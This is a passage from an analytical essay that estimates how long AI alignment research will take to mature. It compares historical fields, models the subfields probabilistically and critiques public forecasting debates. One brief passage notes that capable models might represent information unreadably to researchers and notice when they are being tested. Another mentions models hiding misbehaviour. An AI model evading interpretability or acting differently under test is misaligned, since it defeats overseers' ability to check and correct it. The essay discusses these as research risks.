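1. Find the chance F that each subfield must reach. F⁵ = 0.5, so F = 0.5^(1/5) = 0.87.
2. Find where a bell curve reaches 0.87, which is 1.13 standard deviations above its middle.
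3. Convert to years: 24 × e^(0.7 × 1.13) is about 53.

If one mature subfield is enough, each subfield needs only a 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 chance of having matured by the median date, which is 1.13 standard deviations below the middle. The median time is then 24 × e^(−0.7 × 1.13), or about 11 years. Counted from 2016, the median date is 2069 if all the subfields must mature and 2027 if one is enough.

With these numbers, there was a 43 percent chance that at least one subfield would have matured by 2026, but none has. Taking that into account moves the early date from 2027 to about 2030.

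The gap between the rules also grows with the uncertainty in each span, because the slowest of five subfields is then likely to be slower and the fastest faster. The range of 15 to 38 years from the previous section corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.55, which gives 45 years for the slowest and 13 for the fastest, instead of 53 and 11.

### When alignment needs some of the parts

Neither rule describes alignment well. Interpretability alone may not be enough because, as Barez and colleagues argue, understanding how a model refuses a request doesn't tell a developer what the model should value. But a failure in any one subfield probably wouldn't make the rest useless either. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* notes that safety in most industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, comes from many layers of precautions, and that cryptography is unusual because a single hard discovery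 can be enough.

If alignment needs any k of n subfields, and each has the same chance F of being finished by a given year, the chance of success is

P = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × F^j × (1 − F)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j subfields out of n. The table finds the year in which P reaches one half.

| Subfields needed, out of five | Median span | Date from 2016 |
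|---|---|---|
| Any one | 11 years | 2027 |
| Any two | 17 years | 2033 |
| Any three | 24 years | 2040 |
| Any four | 34 years | 2050 |
| All five | 53 years | 2069 |

If alignment needs three of the five subfields to mature, the estimated date is the same as if it were one field with a median of 24 years. Two people who agree about every subfield can still reach dates a decade apart if one thinks alignment needs three of them and the other thinks it needs four.

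The formula treats all subfields alike, but only some of them could replace each other. Hubinger thinks that supervising models by their behaviour will get harder as they become more capable, but sees no similar reason why examining their internal workings should get harder. On that view, interpretability could stand in for scalable oversight if oversight failed. If alignment needs at least one of those two, plus the other three subfields, the chance is (2F − F²) × F³ and the median is about 44 years, nine fewer than if all five were needed.

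Barez and colleagues give a reason to doubt that treating alignment as several fields would shorten the estimate. A sufficiently capable model might learn to represent information in ways that researchers can't read, just as models have begun to notice when someone is testing them. Interpretability and oversight could then both fail for the same reason.

Some subfields may also have to wait for others. If researchers need good model organisms to test a one-shot training process, the times these two subfields take to mature add up. Two subfields in sequence, each with a median of 24 years and the same uncertainty, have a combined median of about 53 years, the same as for five subfields that researchers can pursue at once.

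### Parts that speed up or stall together

The calculations so far assume that the subfields progress independently. But the same companies pay for much of the work, and a cut in their budgets would slow all of it. AI agents that are good at research could also speed up all of it. The next table applies a shared correlation to the logarithms of the five spans, where 0 means the spans are independent and 1 means they are identical.

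| Correlation between subfields | Median if all five are needed | Median if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 years | 11 years |
| 0.25 | 48 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 42 years | 14 years |
| 0.75 | 36 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 24 years | 24 years |

The two rules give closer estimates as the correlation between subfields rises, and at a correlation of 1 the five subfields behave as a single field. Correlation helps a planner who needs all five to succeed, because the subfields are more likely to be quick at the same time, but it hurts one who needs only one success, because the five attempts are more likely to fail together.

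Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment. It could be negative between some subfields, because they compete for researchers and computers. Barez and colleagues warn that heavy spending on interpretability could take resources from other safety work, which would push the two medians further apart.

### Older fields were bundles too

The comparison fields also had parts that matured at different times. Researchers had a verified kernel 39 years after computer security began, but the field as a whole is still unfinished after 56 years. Cryptography's shared-key ciphers matured before its public-key methods, and insulin from bacteria came decades before gene editing for sickle-cell disease.

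Comparing one part of alignment with a whole field can therefore badly mislead a planner. The 25 years for cryptography cover one central method, while the 56 years for computer security cover everything the field set out to protect. A planner who compares scalable oversight with cryptography and interpretability with computer security might conclude that oversight will mature decades sooner, even though much of the difference comes from how much of each field was measured.

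The five-subfield example can go wrong in a similar way, by counting the wait for the slowest part twice. The 24-year figure started from the spans of comparison fields, most of which had several parts. If those fields had five parts each and needed all of them, the 24 years would already include the wait for the slowest one. Requiring all five parts lengthened the median by a factor of 2.2, so a typical part would have taken only about 11 years (24/2.2). The 53-year figure comes from giving each part 24 years and then requiring all five, so it is right only if 24 years is a fair estimate for a single subfield.

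The opposite mistake is to pick the part of a field that succeeded and use the time it took as the estimate for all of alignment. Using the verified kernel's 39 years, for example, means choosing the one that succeeded from many approaches to computer security. In effect, this applies the "any one is enough" rule to the past, and it supports a forecast for alignment only if one success would be enough there too.

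### The case for keeping one field

Alignment's subfields are hard to separate because the same people and ideas move between them. The consultancy Arb Research reviews the field every year, and the *Methodology* page of its 2025 review describes about 70 research agendas. The reviewers let a person or paper appear under several agendas because a clean division would have been inaccurate. They also split and merged agendas as they worked, and expect to adapt the list in coming years.

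Even the main division of the field changed within a year. In 2024 the reviewers separated work on understanding models from work on controlling them. In 2025 Arb Research separated research that looks inside models from research that studies only their behaviour. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher, begins with teaching models human goals, followed by scalable oversight. A subfield's age is hard to determine when its boundaries depend on who drew them and when.

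Each part also needs its own start date, which is harder to settle than the date for alignment as a whole. Barez and colleagues trace interpretability back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that parts of a small network could learn to represent recognisable concepts. Others might start in 2014, when researchers visualised what each layer of an image network detects, or in 2020, when Olah's team published *Zoom In*. Adding molecular biology's 44 years to these dates gives 2030, 2058 or 2064.

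Splitting the field also leaves less evidence for each part. Four comparison fields are already too few for a reliable estimate of alignment as a whole, and only one or two of them resemble any particular subfield. A single past case can't show how much the time to maturity varies, and that variation had a large effect on the combined date.

Finally, every extra step adds a choice that people can argue over. A planner who treats alignment as one field and picks one comparison field has four options. With five subfields, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign the four comparison fields and five rules for how many subfields must succeed, which makes 5,120 possible forecasts. Choices about start dates and correlation add more. A person who wants a particular date is far more likely to find it among 5,120 forecasts than among four.

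One span for the whole field is therefore the safer choice for estimating a single overall date. Separate spans are more useful to a funder choosing between subfields, since a single date for alignment gives no reason to prefer oversight over interpretability. That funder usually doesn't need to combine the spans, because the decision depends on how the subfields compare.

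## Judging a comparison that someone else proposes

Most people who use a historical estimate did not make it. They read that alignment will take 30 years because research fields take 30 years, or that it is as hard as the Apollo programme, and have to decide how far to believe the claim. Three public arguments about advanced AI show where such comparisons go wrong. Evidence would have settled most of the disputed points, but the people arguing did not have it.

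### Hanson and Yudkowsky on jumps in growth

The argument that gave reference-class tennis its name started from a forecast Hanson made in 2008. He had listed the few times in history when growth abruptly sped up, and he measured growth in each period by its doubling time. Yudkowsky repeats the figures in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The last column gives the previous period's doubling time divided by the current one's.

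| Period | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | 57 times, at today's rate |

Hanson expected another jump, after which the economy would double every week or two. The three past speed-ups vary too much to support such an exact figure. If the next jump matched one of them, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to 20, 37 or 96 days. Hanson's forecast is faster than all three, so he must have counted the earlier jumps differently or expected a bigger one. There are no other past jumps to narrow the range.

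A commenter called taw chose a different class. He grouped the belief that AI will rapidly improve itself with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by his count, had ever come true. Yudkowsky then made up another class to show how easy it is to invent one. It contained the origin of life and the point at which human design began to outdo evolution, from which one would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look foolish. He pointed out that whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that the event resembled their class and not the others.

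Taw's is the only one of these claims that could have been checked at the time, by collecting old predictions of a transformed world and counting how many came true. The count would depend on who made the list, because once a prediction comes true, people forget that it sounded wild. A fair list would include the physicist Leo Szilard's 1930s prediction of nuclear weapons as well as prophecies of the apocalypse.

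Yudkowsky accepted some forecasts based on past cases, such as predicting when students will finish an essay from when they finished earlier ones. There are many past essays, similar causes delay each of them, and the next essay differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from each other. He compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Farming and self-improving AI are not similar enough for this kind of forecast.

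A very mixed class can meet half of Yudkowsky's condition too easily. Cryptography and bioethics, for example, have so little in common that alignment is probably no further from either than they are from each other. But the four comparison fields fail the other half, because different forces set their pace. Molecular biologists had to work out difficult chemistry, whereas bioethicists had to persuade institutions. The four fields are therefore not a barrel in Yudkowsky's sense.

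Hanson answered in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had never meant one projection to end the discussion. He thought the inside and outside views differed only by degree. Yudkowsky's inside view also relied on general concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to know how well other people had predicted things with them.

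The demand is fair and applies to both men. A record of past forecasts, with the date, method and outcome of each, would have met it. Forecasting tournaments have since produced such records, but only for short-term questions. As an easier test, Yudkowsky suggested listing the events as bare facts, without calling them a class or a trend, and seeing how much anyone could infer from them.

The same thread contains a smaller dispute about meeting aliens. Hanson thought past contacts between societies were the obvious guide. Yudkowsky asked why he should not plot how peaceful those contacts had become as technology advanced, and conclude that aliens would be very peaceful. The same history could be read as an average or as a trend. A planner has this choice with research fields too, since later ones might mature faster. The four comparison fields, in order of start date, took 44, 22, over 56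 and 25 years, which is no clear trend.

In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that reference-class tennis stops once somebody has a model that explains the cases. His example is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A minister who rewards schools for higher test scores may get higher scores without better teaching. People could argue endlessly about whether central banks, which try to raise GDP, belong in the same class as schools. The explanation settles the question, because schools control their own scores, while no shoe factory can gain anything by faking its tiny share of GDP.

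Armstrong thought Hanson's series had no such explanation behind it. It rested on a few hand-picked points, and each jump already had a decent explanation of its own. When a commenter disagreed, Armstrong asked whether finding a trove of new documents about the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural revolution or of future technology. The commenter said that a large enough trove might change his. He suggested that the last three jumps could share a cause in the way innovations spread, and complained that Armstrong was repeating his conclusion without giving reasons. Estimates of how fast innovations spread before and after each jump would have helped, but neither had any.

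Forecasts of how long alignment will take do badly by Armstrong's standard because nobody has a model that explains why cryptography took 25 years and molecular biology 44. Such a model might use the speed of experiments and whether a field inherited a theory. It could be tested by predicting how long a field left out of the calculation took to mature. Armstrong does allow past cases to be used without a detailed model to expose human bias. "Researchers usually underestimate how long their work will take" is therefore a safer claim than "alignment will take 35 years".

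### Wei Dai on the history of philosophy

In 2013 some people around Yudkowsky's institute hoped that a small team could build the first highly capable AI and make sure it was friendly, meaning that it would act in people's interests. Carl Shulman, who had worked there, expected such a team to set itself very high standards of proof and to abandon any design that it could not show to be safe. Dai, the programmer who compared security with alignment, doubted this in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013). His argument has three steps:

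1. Any design for a friendly AI makes many philosophical assumptions, and some of them might become permanent.
2. Philosophers have made progress, but they have fully solved virtually no important problem.
3. A team is therefore very unlikely to have correct answers to all the problems its design raises, and can foresee that it will miss its own standard.

Dai quoted Yudkowsky's rule about barrels and asked whether anyone thought it did not apply here.

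The best reply to Dai's comparison was that it left out philosophy's successes. When people solve a philosophical problem, they stop calling it philosophy. Galileo and Newton were philosophers to their contemporaries, but their questions now belong to physics. Histories of research usually have the opposite fault and leave out failures. Computer security, like philosophy, may be missing some of its successes. It counts as unfinished after 56 years partly because cryptography, which supplies its most dependable methods, counts as a separate field.

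Someone in the thread quoted the philosopher David Chalmers on how to test this. A 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers found that they typically split between 50–50 and 70–30 on major questions. That proves little, since today's big questions are the ones still open. Chalmers wanted to know what philosophers considered the big questions in 1611, 1711 and so on, how far their successors came to agree on the answers, and how this compared with agreement in mathematics and physics. He predicted that philosophy would show less agreement. Historians could attempt a rough version of this comparison using books from each period.

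Dai accepted part of the objection and narrowed his class. Most of the problems that left philosophy had solutions that people could check by a proof or an experiment, and he did not think the problems in designing a friendly AI were like that. Another participant answered that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. Franklin recommends this kind of narrowing, but Dai did it after hearing the objection. A historian could test whether checkability matters by rating old problems on how checkable they seemed at the time, without looking at which ones were later solved.

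Yudkowsky instead answered that hard philosophical problems have simple solutions, which would fit on a page once the confusion was gone. Dai replied that a short answer can be hard to find, as with P versus NP, where the answer is only a yes or a no. Yudkowsky also said that philosophers who disagree about free will were not in his reference class, because they worked so differently from him. The only person he named as relevant was Gary Drescher, who he thought had solved free will the same way he had. He said he would be nervous if Drescher had then spent decades using similar methods on the next problem and got nowhere.

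Yudkowsky deserves credit for naming evidence that would worry him. But anyone who counts only the people who reached his own answer will always find that they were right. Dai proposed other people for the comparison, including the inventors of utilitarianism and of Bayesian decision theory, who had all missed problems that others found later. He feared that the team would get an answer wrong while believing it was right. The useful figure would be the share of confidently announced solutions that still stood 20 years later, but nobody in the thread had it.

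Another participant questioned whether a team needed to solve such problems. The team could instead try to build a system that left people in control, or one that pursued what they would want after thinking for longer. He asked Dai for one hard problem that somebody had to solve first. Dai could not name one because he thought each design raised different problems. A list of designs, each with a problem it could not avoid, would have moved the argument forward.

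Dai returned to the subject in *the argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019). Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as a reason to think that a fairly good future requires a great deal of philosophical progress. Similarly, a reference class of slow-maturing fields can justify starting work early even if it is too weak to support a date.

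### Olah's scale of difficulty

In a 2023 thread, Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a chart of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes the thread as informal. Olah argued that people should support whatever research goes beyond what others are already doing, since nobody knows where alignment falls on the scale; he was not estimating a date.

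Hubinger used the chart in 2025 to explain why he was still worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he said that alignment was at the steam-engine mark or easier if developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect. He doubted that it was as hard as P versus NP, but thought it could still be at the Apollo mark. In his view, the evidence so far did not rule that out, because people could still check what models were doing and models that misbehaved hid it badly.

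In early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce catastrophic misalignment as models grew. By late 2025, after models had grown a great deal without this happening, he had lowered his estimate to between 1 and 5 percent. A reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thought he should have lowered it further, since capable systems had turned out not to look like ruthless optimisers.

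The two could have settled more by agreeing in advance how what developers see would differ between the Apollo mark and the steam-engine mark. Hubinger's definition supplies part of such a test. For example, Anthropic's difficulty in finding the most worrying behaviour before release counts against the steam-engine mark.

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens objected that even this level of difficulty is frightening. He notes that Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam vehicle only in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, which earlier steam machines had not needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, with the pumps to learn from, when any mistake would kill you. He argues that developers who align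 one AI system and then scale it up to superintelligence would be in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that there would be no second try. Even if alignment is easy and its methods carry over to superintelligence, Dickens puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent.

Several readers replied that Dickens had misread the chart. One took "steam engine" to mean that alignment needs about as much total work as the steam engine did, so the axis could be roughly in person-hours. Another took it to mean that methods like today's would keep working all the way up, in which case no single attempt is critical. One also objected that Dickens had shown that new faults could appear at the next step, not that they were likely to. Developers could gather evidence on how likely such faults are by recording, at each new model, which methods from the previous one still work. Olah could settle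 what the axis measures by answering the question himself.

In 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tried to quantify the marks using rough estimates from AI models.

| Problem | Period | Length | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700–1900 | 200 years | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 69 years | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, unsolved | Since 1971 | 55 years | 3,000–6,000 so far |
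| Alignment and AI safety, unfinished | Since 2001 | 25 years | 3,600–27,000 so far |

These figures undermine the idea that the chart measures effort. The essay gives a rough guess that P versus NP might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, about as much as steam engine safety, yet Olah placed it beyond Apollo. The essay concludes that past the Apollo mark the scale measures how much a problem depends on new ideas that money cannot buy. The steam engine and Apollo rows are also not quite comparable, because the steam engine row covers only safety work while the Apollo row covers all of rocketry.

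Ranking the fields by calendar time gives yet another order. Steam engine safety took about three times as long as the work that led to Apollo, although Olah put the steam engine at the easier end. Someone who adds 200 years to 2016 because alignment looks "only as hard as the steam engine" would expect it to mature in 2216, and someone who uses Dickens's dates would expect 2087. Neither forecast is sensible, because a ranking by difficulty cannot be turned into years. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* warns that even its own more detailed scale gives only an order, and that some steps may be much larger than others.

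The effort figures are more useful for a budget. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done. With a middle figure of 10,000 person-years so far, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. That is several times the work on steam engine safety and at most about a thirtieth of the work on rockets.

### Naming the method

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the progress of AI, proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and instead name the method they used. Someone had told him that anyone trying to understand an AI system rapidly reaching and passing human abilities must take the outside view, because nobody has ever seen this happen. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since past cases help most when there are plenty of them.

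The phrase had originally meant reference-class forecasting. By 2021 Kokotajlo had also heard people use it for:

- extending a trend;
- combining several methods with weights chosen by intuition;
- deferring to experts or markets;
- shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias;
- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird.

One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive was on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He objected that experiments support starting from a reference class, but people claim the same support for the other methods they call outside views. This would be harder if they had to name the method they used. Readers told that "four past fields took 22 to over 56 years" could ask about the fields, and readers told that "an expert I trust thinks 30" could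 ask about the expert.

Kokotajlo wanted people to use the word "analogy" for a comparison with a few loosely similar cases. By that rule, the 35-year median for alignment is an analogy, even though it is a calculated figure.

Yudkowsky replied that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting" because that term has prestige. He suggested using "analogy" whenever the new case differs from the past cases more than the past cases differ from each other. Kokotajlo thought the change would still help, because anyone who claims a reference class has to say which one and why. Another reader doubted that the distinction was so clear, since even assuming that this year's Christmas shopping will resemble the last ten years' is a judgment, though a much easier one.

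The most detailed objection came from a reader who had rarely seen the confusion, and who preferred "an outside view" to "the outside view". He worried that people who gave up loose comparisons would reason even worse without them. Some had argued, for example, that AI reached roughly insect-level intelligence just as computers reached an insect's processing power, so human-level AI would follow soon after computers matched the human brain. But Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached insect level in the 1970s, and in a book around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec had also said that AI had reached it. Clever people had been forming the same impression for decades, which was a good reason to doubt it.

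That example supports Kokotajlo as much as his critic, because the comparison persuades only once its members are named and dated. A new label gives the reader something to check, though it won't stop anyone from choosing a convenient class.

### Six questions for "fields take 30 years"

A reader who meets a claim of this kind can ask:

1. **Which start?** The claim should date alignment and the past fields by the same rule. Cryptography's span is 52 years or 25, depending on the start.
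2. **Which milestone?** Molecular biology's span is 15 years or 44, depending on the milestone.
3. **Which fields are missing?** Failed fields drop out of histories, and solved problems may drop out under another name.
4. **Do unfinished cases count?** Leaving them out makes fields look quicker, as it would in Snodin and Kinniment's sample.
5. **What changes if one field is swapped?** If the answer moves by a decade, the choice of that field needs a defence.
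6. **Did the choice come before the result?** A list of fields with a date on it, written before anyone calculated the spans, is the best evidence.

A reader's comment from 2023 is a good test case. Soares had written that adding alignment researchers hardly shortens the work, because each new leader goes in a different direction. The reader agreed, and added that new and demanding fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to become "normal science", with several generations of researchers and an established body of criticism. He estimated that alignment was 10 to 15 years old and concluded that it needed at least another 25 to 35 years.

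The subtraction is wrong, regardless of the history. Taking 10 to 15 years from 30 to 40 leaves 15 to 30, so the earliest date should be 2038, not 2048.

If alignment was 10 to 15 years old in 2023, it started between 2008 and 2013, which matches none of the usual start dates of 2000, 2014 and 2016. The comment gives no start date for any other field. Its milestone, normal science, is closest to standard practice, which the four comparison fields reached after 10, 22, 34 and 35 years, a median of 28. Thirty years is therefore a reasonable middle value, but "at least 30" is not reasonable, because cryptography and bioethics took less time. The commenter also expected alignment to become applicable by then, which sounds more like dependable results, and computer security has not produced those in 56 years.

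He named no fields, so nobody can tell which he left out or whether he counted unfinished ones. With the four fields as a stand-in, swapping just one can change the median a good deal. Replacing cryptography with fusion power, which is still unfinished, raises the median from 28 to 34.5 years. Replacing molecular biology instead with a second field as quick as cryptography lowers it to 16. He already agreed with the essay when he offered the figure to support it, and he cited only his own observations.

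His reason can be tested. He wrote that the founders' ideas are so compelling that a younger generation needs 20 to 30 years to develop serious criticism of them. Serious criticism came sooner in the comparison fields. Goldwasser and Micali showed what was missing from public-key encryption six years after Diffie and Hellman proposed it. Clouser and Gert attacked the four principles of bioethics 11 years after Beauchamp and Childress published them, and McLean exposed the gap in Bell and LaPadula's theorem after 14 years. Three cases from the same few fields are weak evidence, and a proper test would date the first serious criticism in 20 or more cases. Until someone does that, his comment supports a guess of about 30 years for alignment to reach standard practice, but it doesn't support a minimum or a date for methods that people can rely on.
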